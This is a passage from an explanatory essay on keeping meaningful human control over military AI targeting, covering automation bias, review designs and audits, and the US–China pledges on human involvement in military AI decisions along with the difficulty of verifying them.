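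Software could adjust for that. Suppose a model was right to be 95 per cent confident that the warehouse was an ammunition store when the picture was new, and that 5 per cent of such buildings change use each year. If hardly any change back, then

confidence today = confidence then × (1 − yearly rate of change)^years = 0.95 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 66%.

The rate of change is invented, and in a war it could be far higher. But even a rough estimate would be less misleading than the original score, and reading the date takes a reviewer only a second or two. Neither the meta-analysis nor *Engaging with AI* tested data age, so the case for displaying it rests on this reasoning and on accidents such as Minab.

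It is less clear that explanations from the AI help. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, people with AI did better when it explained itself, but not when their results were compared with those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

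*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments, with 731 people in all, that suggest a reason for the conflict. Explanations reduced excessive reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A paragraph on why the building is probably an ammunition store would not meet this condition, because an analyst would have to repeat much of the research to check it. Two dated pictures side by side, with the relevant doorway circled, might meet it.

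### More options, or an opponent

In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) want AI to generate several options, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. They also want it to point out faults in people's reasoning and leave the choice to them. French and Lindsay hope that this will prevent automation bias and keep responsibility with a person.

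Their evidence is mainly about the danger. In a flight simulator, people with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. In another simulator study, an automated checklist recommended shutting down one engine although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the recommended engine, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. Neither experiment tested a list of options.

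A longer list may not help much if the software also ranks it. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves that, in its model, a person who takes the machine's ranking as the truth always makes the pair less accurate than the machine alone, however many options it offers, because the person adds mistakes but no information. The options should also differ in kind. Someone choosing among three ways of bombing the warehouse has to assume that it is the right building, while "watch it for a day" and "take a new picture" leave that open. Each extra option takes time to read, so a headquarters would probably want three or four rather than the hundreds that the Air Force's software produced.

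Assigning a second analyst or a second model to argue that the recommendation is wrong counters confirmation bias more directly. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports that an AI in this role reduced over-reliance on AI but increased under-reliance, so people rejected more good advice. An AI that analysed the evidence without recommending anything reduced both errors when its performance was poor.

An AI critic can also make it easier for junior staff to speak. In a study of group decisions, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said of the critic, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the critic was worth the effort if the group reached the same decision anyway. Making it easier to disagree matters in any army, and perhaps especially in the PLA if its officers have the reasons Lim describes for agreeing with superiors.

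The critic needs different evidence as well as a different role. A critic who can see only the military database would find nothing wrong with the warehouse, but one who can ask a local source or search public maps might find the clinic in ten minutes. That is too long to wait when a missile is incoming, but a strike on a building can usually be delayed that long.

### Minimum times and caps

A minimum review time is meant to keep officers from approving a machine's recommendation automatically. The closest experimental evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think*, which tested a 30-second wait and found that it did not differ significantly from the other forcing designs. But participants waited before they saw the advice and could form their own view first, whereas ARI's proposed five seconds would start after the officer has seen the recommendation.

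Research on pathologists also suggests that haste makes anchoring worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures anchoring with a "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The pathologists averaged 0.51, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. If officers behaved similarly, one who first expected ten civilian deaths and then saw the AI's estimate of two would settle on about six.

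A compulsory wait does not make anyone look at the file, and 30 seconds on each of 1,000 targets takes more than eight hours of staff time. Designs that force people to deliberate can even backfire. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, and *Who Does What?* warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors.

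None of these experiments tested a cap on how many targets one person may approve, but there is an organisational argument for one. At five minutes each, a reviewer could check 144 targets in a twelve-hour shift without a break. If the cap were 100 per shift, a commander who wanted 1,000 approvals would have to find ten reviewers or drop some targets, rather than let reviewers hurry. A reviewer could still approve all 100 in the first half-hour, so a cap works best with a minimum time per target. Defence against incoming missiles would need an exemption from both.

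### Approving limits in advance

When nobody can review each target, a person can still decide where, when and against what a weapon may act. The US Navy already does this with Aegis, whose automatic mode, according to Kahn and colleagues, fires at threats that meet preset criteria.

Scholars disagree about whether this counts as meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Peter Asaro, who holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, with Mark Roorda, who thinks a commander can keep control by planning properly and using the weapon only where it will behave as intended. They agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon. They also partly agree with Asaro, since they deny that current robots would remain under control if they attacked unsupervised in a changing,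 disorderly setting.

Much depends on how tight the limits are. Suppose a drone hunting for launchers mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for them. Then

expected false alarms = civilian trucks per hour × hours of search × 0.02.

A 20-minute search of a valley with three trucks an hour would produce an average of one false alarm in every 50 missions. A full day's search over a town with 200 trucks an hour would produce 96 false alarms in a single mission. The weapon is equally accurate in both places, so almost all of the difference comes from the limits the commander sets on where and how long it searches.

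Advance approval takes the least time at the moment of attack, and it lets a commander decide without the pressure that encourages automation bias. But it removes the chance to notice something unexpected. It also moves any human bias to an earlier stage. A commander who is already sure that no civilians use a valley will set loose limits, and no one will check again before the attack and notice a school bus there.

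### Training people to disagree

Training appeals to armies because it takes no time during an attack, but training that works is hard to find. Teaching people about their biases has had mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after such training, and another study in which medical students did not. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason.

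Practice with the system's failures seems more promising than lectures on bias, because people learn to agree with software that is always right in drills. Patriot crews in 2003 had little such practice. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular recertification of their units. Recertification matters because software changes, and a crew that learned last year's weaknesses may be looking for the wrong ones.

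Operators also need practice without the software. French and Lindsay point out that the US Naval Academy dropped courses in navigating by the stars and later restored them, partly so that officers could tell when electronic navigation was failing. An analyst who has only identified buildings with an AI label on the screen may have little basis for rejecting the label.

Armies could also change how they choose reviewers. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work well with AI correlates only moderately with the ability to solve problems alone (0.64 at most). The best unaided analyst is therefore a good candidate for reviewing the software's proposals, but armies would need to test candidates with the software to be sure.

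### Telling real review from formal approval

A military could find out whether its reviewers are really deciding anything. The easiest figure to collect is how often they overrule the AI's proposals but, as with the strikes in Iran, that figure means little unless someone also knows which proposals were wrong.

Planted errors solve that problem, because the tester knows the right answer. *To Trust or to Think* used them, and so did *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), whose participants practised with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate and then faced one whose predictions the researchers had partly reversed. A headquarters could mix altered files into its normal queue, with a separate officer keeping the list and a lock that stops any planted target from reaching a weapon. It would have to plant sound targets too. A simple score is

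discrimination = share of wrong targets rejected − share of sound targets rejected.

Two units can have the same overrule rate but very different scores. If each reviews 50 wrong and 150 sound test targets and rejects 40 of the 200, both have an overrule rate of 20%. A unit that rejects 35 wrong targets and 5 sound ones scores 70% − 3% = 67 points. A unit that rejects 10 wrong targets and 30 sound ones scores 20% − 20% = 0, which is no better than rejecting targets at random.

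Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a hospital that the software fails to mark, since the flight simulator results suggest that people miss omissions especially often. The tests must also be large enough to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a unit catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80 per cent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent.

Short decision times are a useful warning sign. If reading a file takes two minutes and an officer approves it in 15 seconds, the officer has not reviewed it. Longer times prove less, because the file may have been open on an unattended screen. It would help to log which pictures and reports the reviewer opened. It would also help to compare times for easy and doubtful cases, since a reviewer who spends exactly 30 seconds on every case is probably waiting for a timer.

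These figures cover knowledge and time, but to check authority, a military would also need to record how often superiors reverse a refusal and whether officers who frequently refuse lose their posts. CSET also recommends that an officer in each unit document both the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. Without such records, it is hard to trace a bad attack to anyone except the person who gave the final approval.

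### The warehouse again

If everything in the warehouse file is seven years old and the old picture does show an ammunition store, the software has read the evidence correctly. But most of the designs still fail in this case unless they lead someone to newer evidence.

| Design | With only the old file | What could reveal the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The analyst also sees an ammunition store | A recent picture |
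| Confidence score | 95%, which was once correct | The date, with a lower score for today |
| Explanation | Accurately points out crates and guards | Links to newer sources |
| Several options | Three ways to bomb the building | An option to look again first |
| Opposing analyst | Little to argue with | Access to sources outside the file |
| Minimum time | Longer to study the old picture | Time to request a new one |
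| Limits in advance | The building is inside the approved area | A maximum age for evidence |
| Training | Little use if exercises always have fresh data | Practice with outdated files |

Having the analyst judge first could even do harm here, because the analyst and the software would agree after apparently independent reviews, making the approving officer surer than before. The functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab to check the intelligence for inconsistencies would also find none if every record were equally out of date.

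A maximum age for evidence is the easiest remedy for this error, because software can check dates instantly and send back only the old files. If 200 of 1,000 proposed targets relied on evidence more than a year old, and each needed 15 minutes of new work, that would take 50 staff hours, or about four people for a twelve-hour shift. Drones and satellites to take the new pictures would probably be scarcer than analysts. But most old records concern things that don't move, such as warehouses, so an army can often wait for the pictures.

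If the picture doesn't come, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the building isn't an ammunition store, and the officer can't know what else it might be. The legal duty to verify a target as far as feasible is a strong reason to refuse. Whether the officer refuses may depend on how the last person who sent a file back was treated.

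## What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

An army can adopt safeguards for human control by itself, but it may hesitate if it thinks its rival won't. In 2024, the United States and China made each other a promise about human control of nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, they made a broader one in November 2026. Neither promise is a treaty or includes a way to verify compliance.

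### The nuclear pledge of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House summary, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary contained the same commitment.

The 2024 pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information behind it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. If an AI warning system reported five missiles that did not exist, as Soviet satellites did in Petrov's case, and a president believed the report and retaliated, neither country would have broken the 2024 pledge, because a person made the decision.

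The Lima commitment also required nothing new of Washington. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), published four months before the Lima meeting, pointed out that the United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022. China therefore had little to gain by bargaining over it. A year after Lima, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) still urged the two governments to work out how to implement and verify it.

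### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that under the agreement "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

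The Chinese account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement with Trump, and does not mention military decisions. Because it does record another agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, the omission of one on military AI is some evidence that Beijing did not regard the matter as settled. It isn't proof, since the summary is short and Bessent may have accurately reported something Xi said at the meeting.

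Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how it will work.

Their accounts had already diverged two months earlier, after Xi's state visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". When asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects" the American wording, in a statement on PLA Daily's website. Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" in November. American officials may again have described something as an agreement when Xi had merely not opposed it.

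Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed during the September visit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to set up a dialogue on AI.

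### "Major", "involved" and "decisions"

Bessent's wording leaves many questions unanswered, even if Xi agreed to all of it. Bessent also gave two versions, a broad one about "any military decisions" and a narrow one about major operations.

| Case | Nuclear pledge, 2024 | "Any military decisions", 2026 | "No major military operation", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches a nuclear weapon by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
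| AI starts an air war by itself | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer sends out a drone, which picks a truck and attacks it | Allowed | Depends on "involved" | Probably allowed |
| A ship's gun fires automatically at a missile while a sailor watches | Allowed | Depends on "involved" | Probably allowed |
| An officer approves a target from Maven after 20 seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
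| AI wrongly reports a nuclear attack and a president retaliates | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The broad version of the promise cannot mean that a person must approve every shot. CNAS (2022), a Washington research institute, observed that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision but shipboard defences did not, and neither navy is likely to give up those defences. Either the promise covers only major operations, or a person counts as "involved" just by switching the system on.

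Nobody has defined "major". The order to begin the Iran war was a major decision. If that order counts as human involvement in the whole operation, the United States could have let software choose all 13,000 of its targets without breaking the promise. Negotiators could instead set a threshold for each strike, such as more than 50 expected civilian deaths. But that threshold would depend on records and estimates that may be wrong. The strike on the school in Minab would probably have fallen below it, because the target database listed the building as a military site.

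The narrow version also leaves out the small encounters from which a war might grow. China-US Focus warns that without good crisis communication, a fast battlefield run by AI could outpace commanders and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. Suppose American and Chinese forces have 50 tense encounters a year, and each carries a 1 per cent chance that an automatic system fires by mistake. The chance of at least one such shot in a year is

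1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

None of the 50 encounters would be a major military operation when the system fired.

Bessent's word, "involved", is weaker than "control". It covers an operator who activates a weapon, a sailor who watches it and an officer who spends an hour reviewing the evidence. US Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so Washington could say it already keeps the promise. China's defence ministry said in March that people should lead (主导) in military uses of AI, which is a stronger standard than involvement. A translator could render "involved" in several ways, and without a joint text nobody knows which one Xi would accept.

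Brookings, another Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University in Beijing bring together American and Chinese experts, who have tried to agree on definitions of AI terms. The experts found that they needed parallel lists of definitions to understand each other, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. But Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that they had not finished a glossary both sides accept. It added that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American list.

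The promise may not cover decision-support systems at all. Maven proposes targets and a person approves them, so formally the software makes no decisions. Bessent's words would then not limit how many targets Maven proposes or how quickly officers must approve them.

### The wider talks

An earlier American initiative, the February 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, explicitly covers decision-support systems. States that endorse it undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, judge when to rely on it, and reduce the risk of automation bias. This comes closer to addressing the problem of the hurried officer than anything the two presidents have reportedly agreed.

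The declaration is not binding, however, and sets no test of whether the training works. Its first version also called for human control over everything critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before issuing a revised text in November 2023. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

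In a 2022 working paper submitted to the United Nations, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. They are lethal, act without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. If a weapon must have all five features, as the paper seems to imply, the ban would cover very few weapons. For example, a drone that hunts launchers by itself would remain legal if it could be stopped after launch.

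Governments took up the question again in Geneva in November 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia, Israel and other large arms producers opposed them. The meeting ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop rules within two years, though it is still undecided whether they will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as no firm commitment. Many rights groups complained that the delay could let technology overtake diplomacy.

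Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text, so some observers and former officers want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did that and quickly got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out the countries whose choices matter most here. The Geneva talks are about weapons, so even a binding agreement might not affect a headquarters that uses AI to draw up target lists.

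### Why nobody can see the person

Arms control has worked best for things that are large and slow to build. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and a country that wants 100 more needs years to dig them. Human control is harder to verify. A Patriot battery has the same radar, launchers and missiles in automatic and manual mode, so a photograph cannot show whether a person has to approve a shot. A software update could also remove the approval step the day after an inspection.

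Inspectors who could read the code would learn more, but they would also learn how a missile recognises its targets, and therefore how to fool it. Neither military is likely to allow that. Even with the code, inspectors could confirm that the system waits for someone to click, but not whether that person had 20 seconds or an hour to decide, or what would happen to an officer who refused.

An inspection doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose Washington thinks it equally likely that China has kept its human checks and that it has secretly dropped them. A country that has kept them always passes the inspection, and one that has dropped them passes with probability *q*. After China passes, the chance that it has kept its checks is

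0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *q*).

| Chance that a cheat passes (*q*) | Justified confidence after China passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% |

In the illustrative assurance game, restraint was the better choice only if a country was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would also show restraint. If the country started out 50 per cent sure, a clean inspection would raise its confidence above two-thirds only if inspectors caught more than half of all cheating. A verbal promise that an honest and a dishonest government would make equally readily should leave Washington's confidence at 50 per cent. CNAS reported in 2022 that neither side trusted the other on the subject.

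The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states preserve evidence of human control instead of opening their software to inspectors. For each attack, the military would store a file of what the operator saw and ordered. It would give an international body only a hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one frame of video in the file would change the hash. If someone later questioned the attack, the military would hand over the file, and the body could confirm that nobody had altered it since the military submitted the hash.

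This protects secrets until a dispute arises, and it works however often the software changes. But it cannot reveal an attack that the military never recorded. A genuine record of an officer clicking "approve" is weak evidence that the officer considered the target, although the time between the picture appearing and the click would help show whether they did. The method suits single drone strikes much better than decision support, where the important choice may be what a language model included in a summary three days earlier.

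### What the two governments could do next

American and Chinese specialists have discussed such problems unofficially since October 2019 in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Its members wrote the essays that Sisson introduces in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Other writers have proposed measures ranging from shared definitions to crisis communication.

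Modern Diplomacy proposes that the two countries jointly refine the definition of meaningful human control, to make each side's thresholds for using AI clearer. This would take little effort, and it would reveal disagreements hidden behind the word "involved". Both militaries would probably object that an enemy could learn from a precise threshold when a human will slow down the response, and they may prefer vague words for that reason.

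It also proposes that each country train its commanders better without waiting for the other. Better training helps a country whatever its rival does, since a commander who accepts a false target harms their own side too. But the training does little to build trust because the rival cannot see it, and evidence that training makes people resist wrong advice is still limited.

The Breaking Defense article recommends extending the nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers. Britain and France have already made similar statements, so the extension would achieve something new only if Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea joined. More signatories would not close the pledge's gap on warning systems. Adding the word "informing" to the pledge might do more, though Washington and Beijing would then have to decide how much AI they accept in early warning.

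The incident channel agreed in September could help after a mistake. When American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error, Washington might have used such a channel to ask Beijing about the cargo. But the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A channel also can't help during an exchange that lasts seconds, so it works only if people have kept the systems on both sides slow enough to leave time for a call.

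Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Publishing Bessent's sentence in English and Chinese would establish whether both presidents had agreed to it, though the promise would still not be verifiable.
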